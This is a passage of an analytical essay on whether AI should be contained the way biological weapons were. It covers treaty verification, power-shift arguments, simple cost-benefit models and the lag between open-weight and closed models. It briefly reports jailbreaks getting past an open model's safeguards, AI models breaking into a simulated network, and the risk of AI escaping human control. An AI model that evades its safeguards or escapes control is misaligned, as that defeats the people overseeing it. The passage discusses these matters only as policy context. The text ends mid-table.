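These are one government's judgments about its adversaries, and no neutral body checks them. American intelligence has erred in both directions. In the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's. The United States justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by a biological threat that turned out not to exist. Members of the convention have exchanged information about their laboratories every year since 1987, but this is voluntary in practice, and just over 110 of them sent in a declaration in 2024. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research.

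Russia has also accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. In 2022 it made this charge in the first complaint any country had brought to the UN Security Council under the convention. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. In June 2026 the Russian defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported the charge, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). A Russian general cited a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the microbes behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. But public health laboratories in many countries study dangerous pathogens, and whether Article I allows the work depends on its purpose, which a map of laboratories and their microbes does not show.

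A case in October 2026 showed how little a suspicious government can do. After a worker at a plague research centre in Siberia died, Russia gave the United States very little information about the death, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The United States told Russia that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations. The State Department also formally requested more information, according to Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). Nothing in these reports indicates work on weapons, but 47 years after Sverdlovsk, the United States still depended on Russia to tell it what had happened.

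Since 2022 the convention's members have had a working group on how to strengthen it, with verification as one of seven topics. By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had only five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The article described progress on a body to follow scientific developments. It also said states remained deeply divided over export controls, with some pressing for easier access to materials and expertise and others defending their right to refuse dangerous sales. When the group met again on December 7, UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded it that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced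 biological weapons* (2026).

The United States ended the last attempt at verification but now proposes to use AI to verify compliance with the convention. President Trump announced the idea at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. That December, the State Department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, gave the main speech at an event in Geneva on how AI could help enforce the convention. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion, which suggests that the plan was at an early stage.

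In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) suggest that an AI monitoring system could look for signs that someone has engineered an organism, pick out unusual patterns in purchases of laboratory supplies, and help distinguish a natural outbreak from a deliberate release. They add that AI could also help violators hide.

This could make cheating riskier, but the basic difficulty with Article I would remain. An engineered microbe may be part of a vaccine project, and a large order of supplies may come from a growing drug company. Somebody would still have to visit the site and ask questions, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. The system would also depend on data from the governments it was meant to monitor.

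### Why so few countries have used the weapons

Supporters of the convention often credit it for the rarity of biological warfare. Guterres told the working group that it had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. Cross and Carus disagree. They think governments have avoided the weapons mainly because they are not very useful, which also makes it easy to sign a treaty against them.

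Their best evidence is the record of states that tried. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale in modern times, against China in the Second World War. (Lewis overlooks this in CEPA when he writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car.) The smaller attacks on record achieved little or nothing. Britain, France and the United States all gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones, and no country has treated biological weapons as its most important military capability. Many programmes began because an enthusiastic scientist persuaded a government that germs could become weapons, and people looked for a military use only afterwards.

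There is also good evidence that the norm, the widely shared belief that these weapons are illegitimate, has some force. Only the United States and Egypt have ever publicly disclosed a biological arsenal while they had one. Other states have hidden their work, often with great effort, which suggests that people care about the rule. Secrecy also makes the weapons less useful, because a government cannot deter an enemy or win prestige with weapons it denies having. The norm is therefore partly responsible for the weapons' low value, which Cross and Carus treat as a separate explanation.

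They argue that the norm cannot be the main restraint, because challenges to it have grown while the number of programmes has not. This isn't very persuasive, since they also describe the norm as intact. Chemical weapons provide a better test. The treaty against them has more members than the biological weapons treaty and a staff of inspectors, yet Syria went on using them after it joined in 2013, when its government was fighting for survival and found them useful. That supports the view that a norm holds best when a government would gain little by breaking it, although people may simply find deliberate disease more horrifying than gas.

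States may have used biological weapons more often than we know. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents covertly against guerrillas, and Cross and Carus believe that such attacks usually go unnoticed. They also say that the number of state programmes is at an all-time low, but they rely on the American findings for this, and they think that intelligence agencies are largely incapable of detecting small secret programmes. We can be much more confident that nobody has fought a large biological war since 1945 than that almost nobody has used the weapons.

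Low military value and a real norm probably both contributed, but low value probably mattered more. Low value explains why use was already rare before the convention existed, while the norm helps explain why the surviving programmes continued in secret. Weaker states matter more to the argument about power than the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons. Meselson had feared that poor countries would take up germs as a cheap alternative to the hydrogen bomb. Cross and Carus cite research on the spread of both kinds of weapon that finds no sign of states using biological weapons as a stopgap while working towards nuclear ones. North Korea, the one poor country that the State Department accuses of having an offensive biological programme, still went to the expense of building nuclear weapons.

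## The argument from a shift in power, premise by premise

Poor countries did not take up germs as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb, as Meselson had feared. But the reasoning behind his fear might still be sound, and it might suit AI better than it suited anthrax. In general form, it goes like this:

1. Some dual-use technologies weaken the leading power by giving others cheap capabilities.
2. The leading power gains by containing such a technology.
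3. The leading power is able to contain it.
4. AI is such a technology.
5. So governments should contain AI as they contained biological weapons.

Meselson made the first two steps of the argument in the interview with Statecraft, but only about weapons. Writers on AI have each supplied parts of the rest. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, for instance, argues that technical, financial and logistical barriers have helped keep nuclear and biological weapons in the hands of a few states, and that AI may end this.

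Whether AI gives other states cheap capabilities, and whether anyone could contain it, are empirical questions. The rest of the argument is easier to examine by reasoning. A technology threatens the leading state in this way when it is cheap, but cheap technologies are usually the hardest to withhold because they don't depend on a scarce ingredient. If a hydrogen bomb cost a dollar, Washington would badly want to stop the sales but would have almost no chance of doing so. The argument works best for a technology that is cheap enough to tempt a poor state but hard enough to make that a rich state could obstruct it.

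### Cheap weapons and strong states

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking what he considered the most urgent question about the new weapon, which was how difficult it was to make. Tanks, battleships and bombers need heavy industry, so they favour rich states. A simple weapon such as the musket "gives claws to the weak" until somebody finds an answer to it. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world back into barbarism or ended the centralised police state. He gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could build one.

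North Korea is one of nine countries that now have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon discusses its case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. North Korea is now quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but Fearon sees no sign that they help it coerce the North Korean government.

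Matthew Kroenig built a general theory on this kind of case in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (2009). He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons is worst for states that could otherwise send conventional forces against the new nuclear power, because they lose some freedom to act. States without that ability lose less, and may benefit when stronger states become more cautious. The leading power is therefore worse off even if nobody ever fires a nuclear weapon.

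Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025) write in *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'* that American officials began to think seriously about this in the early 1960s, after France sought its own bomb to assert its independence. They trace American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons to self-interest. They also think that allies' nuclear weapons reduce American power, since an ally with a bomb is more likely to act independently and may drag the United States into a crisis. If they are right, even Meselson's second-best outcome, in which only America's friends had strategic weapons, would considerably harm American interests.

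At least one dual-use technology, nuclear technology, has weakened the leading power by arming others. A nuclear arsenal is expensive, but it costs much less than an army that could hold off the United States.

### Three ways to shift power

A technology can shift power between nations without levelling it. It may concentrate power by strengthening the leading state most, or it may let one strong challenger overtake the leader while weak states gain little or nothing.

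RAND, an American research organisation, has written scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. According to a summary reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025), decentralised development of AGI could strengthen America's rivals, especially China, while centralised development might strengthen the United States and leave others behind. Both would be large shifts in power, but they would give Washington opposite reasons to act.

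Meselson's reasoning applies only to a levelling technology, meaning one that adds little to the most powerful nation's strength and a great deal to everyone else's. That nation has no particular reason to want other technologies gone.

Suppose instead that a new kind of AI worked only in data centres so expensive that only one country could afford them. That country would grow stronger by keeping the AI. The other countries would have a reason to want limits, but they would be least able to impose them. Orwell expected something like this from the real atomic bomb. He thought the great powers might tacitly agree not to use it on each other and threaten only people who could not retaliate.

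The leader might still have a reason to be careful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what could happen if rivals came to believe that AI would let the United States get its way on everything indefinitely. They are not at all sure that such an advantage is possible. But a government that feared for its country's survival might attack before the United States gained that advantage, even at some risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

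This is difficult because a promise that holds back a country of today's strength might not hold back one that had become far stronger, and the officials who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure what the United States could do or would want to do, because a modest amount might then be enough to prevent a war. Their proposal would let the United States keep the technology, though, and it responds to the fear of provoking others rather than to Meselson's fear of what others would acquire.

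Fearon thinks the danger to rivals is smaller than many people suppose. He expects a country with nuclear weapons to remain too dangerous to invade, whatever AI its enemy has, because nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions. He may be right, but his argument would reassure only nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear could also start a war.

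The fear that a challenger will overtake the leader leads to different advice again. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares American and Chinese prospects in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It recommends that the United States keep its technology from aiding Chinese AI development and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China. None of these steps resembles Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969. Giving up AI would be the quickest way to let China pull ahead.

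One technology could have all of these effects, depending on how people use it. Fearon doubts that AGI would upset the military balance between nuclear powers, but he expects it to help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction and run campaigns that destroy trust in governments. So "AI" may be too broad a category for the argument. The argument could hold for a system that helps small groups attack power grids but fail for one that manages a navy's logistics.

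### When giving up a technology pays

The leading power's gain from containing a levelling technology is less obvious when it must give up the technology too, because it then loses whatever the technology was worth to it. A simple model can compare the gain with the loss, using invented numbers purely for illustration.

Let G be what the leader gains from keeping the technology, and L what it loses if rivals adopt it. Let p be the chance that rivals adopt it if the leader keeps it, and q the chance that they adopt it if the leader gives it up. A leader that keeps the technology can expect a result of G − pL. A leader that gives it up can expect −qL. Renunciation is better when −qL is greater than G − pL, which is the same as:

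(p − q) × L > G

The leader should renounce, in other words, when its example reduces the expected damage from rivals by more than the technology is worth.

| | Biological weapon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from keeping it (G) | 1 | 50 |
| Loss if rivals adopt it (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of adoption if the leader keeps it (p) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Chance of adoption if the leader gives it up (q) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
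| Damage avoided by renouncing, (p − q) × L | 10 | 5 |
| Result of keeping it, G − pL | −29 | −45 |
| Result of renouncing it, −qL | −20 | −90 |

On these numbers, the leader should give up the biological weapon and keep the AI, even though it expects more harm from rivals' AI (95) than from rivals' biological weapons (30). The choice depends on how much of the danger the leader's own restraint would remove, so a technology can be very dangerous to the leader without giving it any reason to renounce it. Restraint would have to cut the chance that rivals adopt AI by more than 50 percentage points to justify giving it up, compared with more than one point for the biological weapon.

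The result depends on the numbers, and someone who thinks AI is worth little to the United States, or that American laboratories are the main source of everyone else's AI, would choose different ones. It also depends on the time frame. American restraint might do little to stop rivals from having powerful AI in twenty years but a lot to stop them from having it in two, since companies abroad learn from American research and build on American open-weight models.

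The assumption that restraint makes any difference is also shakier than Meselson thought. The Soviet programme grew after Nixon ended the American one. The political scientists Gartzke and Kroenig write that there is "little systematic evidence" that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons. Miller (2024), in a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that American policies on arms control and disarmament were not a major factor in whether key countries made commitments against their spread. Nuclear weapons are more useful than germs, so other countries may have been less inclined to follow an example of restraint. Still, the ten-point reduction in the table may be too large.

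If so, renunciation in 1969 made sense mainly because G was so small. G may even have been negative, since Laird thought the biological programme was endangering the chemical one. When G is negative, the leader should give the weapon up even if nobody follows. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, similarly considers the treaties against biological and chemical weapons an easier case for arms control because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons available.

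The model leaves out at least two things that matter for AI. First, it assumes that rivals' adoption hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader has the technology itself. That was roughly true of biological weapons, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It is much less likely to be true of AI, because a country without advanced AI might find it harder to defend its networks against a country that had it. If rivals' adoption caused a loss of 150 instead of 100 for a leader that had renounced the technology, the result of renouncing would fall from −90 to −135. That is worse than keeping the technology (−95), even if AI brought the leader no gain.

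The other consideration that the model omits favours containment. The model treats renunciation only as an example that others may or may not follow, but a leader can also offer restraint in exchange for restraint. If a binding agreement reduced the chance of rivals' adoption from 0.95 to 0.3, it would avoid damage of 65, which is more than the 50 that AI is worth in the table. A leader might then reasonably agree to give up a valuable technology that it would refuse to give up alone, but it would need good evidence that its rivals were complying. Trager notes that checking compliance mattered less for biological and chemical weapons because powerful states cared less about them. The United States could tolerate failing to detect a Soviet biological arsenal, but it would be much more reluctant to risk the same mistake about AI.

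### Keeping a technology and denying it to others

A leader that chooses denial keeps the technology and its gain G. It pays a cost C for the controls, which reduce the chance that rivals adopt the technology from p to some lower figure, d. Its expected result is G − C − dL, compared with G − pL if it does nothing. G appears on both sides and cancels, so denial pays when:

(p − d) × L > C

The calculation no longer depends on the technology's value to the leader, which is why denial appeals to governments when the technology is too useful to give up. If export controls cut the chance that rivals adopt AI from 0.95 to 0.8, they avoid damage of 15 and are worth having if they cost less than that. At a cost of 10, the leader ends up with −40, slightly better than doing nothing and far better than renouncing. If the controls cut the chance only to 0.9, they avoid damage of 5 and are not worth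 a cost of 10.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for denial, which means keeping AI chips, research secrets and the parameters of advanced models away from illegitimate users. It compares controls on chips to export controls on uranium, chemical weapons and biological agents. The comparison draws on the part of biological weapons policy that keeps dangerous supplies from the wrong customers, not on the renunciation of the weapons.

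Besides the salaries of customs officers, C includes lost sales and any help the controls give foreign competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a forecast that one set of restrictions on AI chips would cost the chipmaker Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. It also cites warnings that foreign manufacturers will learn to do without American parts, and an argument from the Brookings Institution that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. The evidence is mixed, though, as the same paper cites an analysis of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the chip controls.

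Denial can also work for a while and then make things worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Allies and rivals built their own systems just because Washington might cut off the service. In the model's terms, controls that provoke other countries to develop substitutes could eventually raise d above p, and such controls would not be worth imposing even if they had no other drawbacks.

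The leading power therefore gains by containing a levelling technology only under certain conditions. Renunciation, or giving up the technology itself, helps the leader only if the technology is worth little to it or its restraint changes what others do. Denial, or keeping the technology from others, helps only if the controls work well enough to outweigh their drawbacks. A useful technology can easily meet the condition for denial and fail the one for renunciation. With the invented numbers, AI does both. But a case for denial doesn't show that AI should be governed like biological weapons, because the United States renounced those weapons and governing AI the same way would mean renouncing it too.

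### Whose interest counts

If containment benefits the leading power, that power has a reason to contain the technology. But the argument concludes that all governments should contain it, and it is hard to see why Brazil or Indonesia should accept a rule whose purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

Kroenig raised this problem for nuclear weapons in the conclusion to *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*. Foreign governments are often reluctant to help the United States stop a distant country from building a bomb. Kroenig writes that these governments understand the strategic consequences "perfectly well". A bomb on another continent does not threaten them and may even help them by restraining the United States.

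Distance may matter less for AI than for nuclear weapons. Attackers can use software against a hospital or a bank from any continent, so more governments might feel threatened by the spread of AI than by a new nuclear arsenal on the other side of the world. But they would be acting on their own fears rather than a wish to preserve the American lead.

A leading country can also offer others something in return for accepting a rule. The United States promised to defend what are now more than 30 allies, partly so that they would not need nuclear weapons of their own. Panda and colleagues call this the most successful tool the country has had against the spread of nuclear weapons. But allies may reconsider if they doubt the promise. Panda and colleagues note that in March 2025, after President Trump had said that allies could no longer count on American protection, Poland's prime minister openly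 raised the possibility of a Polish bomb.

Trager suggests a similar bargain for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. He thinks arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He therefore proposes that a few states keep the technology and that states which go without it receive security guarantees. Alternatively, governments might ban only the simpler versions that many countries could build. The most capable states would then have a reason to police the ban, since it would protect their special status. This is very close to Meselson's reasoning, and it may be the most realistic way to get a rule. But the other countries would be giving up the versions they could afford, so they would want something in return.

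In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel". Leading states and companies would set common standards, such as distinct hardware for military systems, so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. Members would have commercial and strategic reasons to take part. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow rules made by others, although they might benefit if the rules made war less likely.

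Someone might reply that the world is more stable when one country is clearly in the lead, so a rule that protects the leader's rank also benefits the states below it. Other governments would have to take a lot of this on trust. Scholars disagree about whether even the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely, and some have argued that "more may be better". A country's view will also depend on how the leader treats it, so Poland and Iran are unlikely to agree about how much they gain from American strength.

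An appeal to shared danger is more convincing. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, its author argues that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to restrict nuclear and then biological weapons because their spread endangered both countries. China and the United States might do the same with AI. The history supports this only in part, because shared danger seems to have made the superpowers better at restraining other countries than themselves. They cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries but kept their own. They also agreed to give up their own biological weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

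Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to study the same question. He started with a single encounter between the United States and China, in which each can cooperate or sabotage the other. Cooperation by both produces the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging, so both do. Root then added decisive new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition made the rivalry worse. But when he added risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, he found that the two could cooperate to stop the spread of AI. The result shows that shared risk could be enough for cooperation given certain payoffs, but not that Chinese and American leaders see the payoffs that way.

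One of RAND's scenarios, "The Corked Bottle", also ends with the world halting the development of AGI. The world halts it because of a large-scale AI malfunction, which endangers everyone regardless of which country is ahead.

An appeal to shared danger changes the argument considerably. It gives Brazil a reason to support limits, but that reason would be just as good if AI left every country's rank unchanged. The danger also applies to the leader's own systems, so the model could include a term H for the harm that the leader expects from its own AI. Renunciation would then benefit the leader when (p − q) × L + H is greater than G. With the table's numbers for AI, H would have to exceed 45. People who think that advanced AI is likely to escape human control may well believe that it does, and they have a serious case for renunciation. That case is about safety, though, since the loss of American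 power contributes only 5 of the 50 points it needs.

### Why a shift in power is not enough

Suppose an American company invents a very cheap fertiliser that triples harvests on poor soil. Within twenty years, several countries that used to import food become rich, spend some of the money on armies, and stop doing what Washington tells them. The fertiliser has weakened the leading power by giving others a cheap capability. The United States would have kept more of its lead by containing the fertiliser, and the government could have done so because the company held the patents and guarded the recipe. Every premise of the argument holds with fertiliser in place of AI, but hardly anyone would conclude that governments should have treated the fertiliser like anthrax.

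A strategist might answer that Washington should have kept the fertiliser recipe secret anyway, because a state's first duty is to preserve its own power. That position is consistent, but it is an argument for economic rivalry and would apply to any invention that helped other countries grow. It would not make the fertiliser a weapon or persuade 189 governments to join a treaty against it.

The obvious way to fix the argument is to require that the technology be able to kill or disable large numbers of people. This condition excludes the fertiliser but still covers anthrax. However, the shift in power then adds little to the argument. A disease that killed equally in every country might leave the ranking of nations unchanged, and governments would still have excellent reason to ban anyone from spreading it.

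In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) offer "strategic asset", a better term than "weapon" for technologies that affect which nations are strong. They call an asset strategic when it scores highly on three factors, which they multiply together. The asset must be important to a country's economy or armed forces. It must have large effects that companies or individual military services ignore when they make their own decisions, and those effects must help or harm one nation more than its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic.

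Several of the assets that qualify are not weapons. Railways qualify from 1850 to 1890, and electricity from 1890 to 1920. Nitrates qualify during the First World War, when Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply and a British blockade cut Germany off from it. Nitrates are used in explosives as well as fertiliser, which gave Germany's enemies a reason to block the supply. The M240 machine gun does not qualify. Infantry need such guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so they need no special attention from national leaders. Ding and Dafoe add that even nuclear weapons may score low if governments already take all their effects into account.

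A strategic technology usually calls for investment and secure supplies. Electricity, for example, changed which nations were strong, and a government that feared falling behind was sensible to build power stations. Sometimes a strategic technology calls for keeping it from rivals, although Ding and Dafoe warn that export restrictions often slow innovation in the country that imposes them.

AI could be strategic in this sense and also have some capabilities that should be treated as weapons. CNAS lists five ways AGI might change the balance between China and the United States: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Faster growth is much like the fertiliser, while new military capabilities could include something like anthrax. If AI will make China richer, then it shifts power, but that alone is not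 a reason to handle it like a biological weapon.

Ding and Dafoe count recombinant DNA technology, the basis of modern genetic engineering, as strategic from 1980 to the present because it can raise productivity in many industries and its benefits spread unevenly between nations. The Biological Weapons Convention permits these industrial uses and forbids only hostile work in biology, which has apparently done much less to change the ranking of nations.

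## Whether AI spreads power or concentrates it

Meselson's reasoning applies to AI only if AI narrows the gap in power between nations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the best evidence that it does. But a few American companies build the most capable models and keep them on their own computers, which is the best evidence that AI instead adds most to the power of whoever is already ahead.

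### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to when people could first download the open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

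Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the historical gap at six to 18 months.

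It isn't clear that the gap is closing, and it seems to go up and down with each release. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and slightly more for 2026. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Hacking is the most important case for national security, and open models are further behind there. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's data to compare closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders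 to prepare.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much time a company can give defenders to prepare. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers concluded that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was similarly good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, and has an interest in finding its product unsafe, but Barry's estimate of the gap is similar.

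Moonshot was more careful and deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing its parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even so, AISI found that the model did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while open models have become more capable.

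### Why the price falls

The economic case that AI spreads power starts from the falling cost of catching up. Building the best model has become more expensive with each generation, but matching last year's best has become cheaper because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing power. One such method is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It handles all the words in a sentence at once, whereas earlier designs read them one at a time and left most of a company's processors idle.

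A poor country can get a trained AI model cheaply by copying the file, but it has to repeat most of the expensive work of enriching uranium to build a nuclear weapon. Encryption spread in a similar way. Academic researchers published powerful methods in the late 1970s, and American export controls became unworkable soon after the early 1990s, when personal computers became fast enough to use those methods.

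Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the best performance available anywhere reached models small enough for consumer hardware within a year. AISI's July tests give an idea of the prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. (AISI worked from advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.)

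This is good evidence that weaker states and small groups will soon have the AI capabilities that the leaders have now. It is weaker evidence that they will narrow the gap, because the leaders will have something better by then. Cryptography is also a doubtful guide to the consequences of AI spreading, because encryption mostly protects people, while AI can help attackers as well as defenders.

### Who uses the open models

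Many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, attributes this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' Republican chairs point to Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

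The chairs accuse Beijing of giving models away to make other countries dependent on China. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. But Huawei's customers needed Huawei for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does. AISI counts this among the benefits of open models. Dependence would have to come from customers needing the next version, or from flaws hidden in the current one. The chairs also worry about such flaws.

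If the chairs are right, the chief beneficiary is China, a strong challenger, so power would shift without being spread more evenly among countries. The gains for weaker countries look more modest so far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a small model on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava without an internet connection, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model. Both projects are useful, but neither will challenge US military power.

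Attackers use open models too. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said these attacks have become cheaper largely because automated hacking tools are widely available, and that attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the FBI has linked one of these tools, Artex, to both criminals and state-sponsored groups.

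The NCSC describes these attacks more cautiously than the "cheap capability" argument would suggest. It says the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more persistently, but their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders also benefit from AI. The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An NCSC official still expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

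More crime makes a rich country poorer and more anxious without making any particular rival stronger. Theft may be the most direct way for a state to gain power from easier hacking. North Korea has stolen money online for years to help pay for its weapons, and better tools would presumably let it steal more. Nothing in the NCSC's account suggests that a weak state has yet used AI to coerce a strong one.

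### What the leading developers keep

AISI's December 2026 results are the best recent evidence that the most advanced AI concentrates power. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and, unlike in earlier tests, no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

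The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't show that the models could get into a well-guarded ministry unnoticed.

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Almost any government or criminal gang could afford that, but they can't easily get the model without its safeguards, because OpenAI gives the more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. So a capability can be very cheap to use and still concentrate power if somebody controls access to it. If OpenAI published the model's parameters, the low price would help spread that power instead.

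The gap between Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November is only four months, about the same as many estimates of how far open models lag. A lag that sounds short can therefore separate a model that never gets in from one that always does. (AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.)

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag produces. If an ability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's ability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. Mozilla applied this formula to the length of task that AI can complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long the work would take a person. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore complete tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long. If task length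 instead doubled every 1.1 months, the same lag would make them 16 times as long.

All these figures probably understate the lead because they count from a model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests a model internally for three months before release, its lead is three months longer than in the published comparisons, and its government may get to use the model during that time.

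Computing power also limits what a country can do with a copied model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a nation's power to depend on both the capability of its AI and the number of advanced chips available to run it. A country with ten times as many chips as another can run ten times as many AI workers on the same model. In a large sample of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China.

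Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the model's parameters helped Moonshot work around the shortage by letting other companies run the model on their own chips, but a country with few chips would still have to rent them from others.

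### How a small lead could grow

A lead might also grow by itself if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and a sufficiently good AI model doubles its owner's rate of progress. The leader gets such a model first and makes a year's worth of progress in the next six months, while its rival makes six months' worth. By then the leader may have a model that speeds up research fourfold.

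The table works through this example with invented numbers. It measures progress in months of work at the original speed, and it assumes that research runs at twice that speed once progress reaches 6 months and at four times that speed once it reaches 18.

| Months from the start | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
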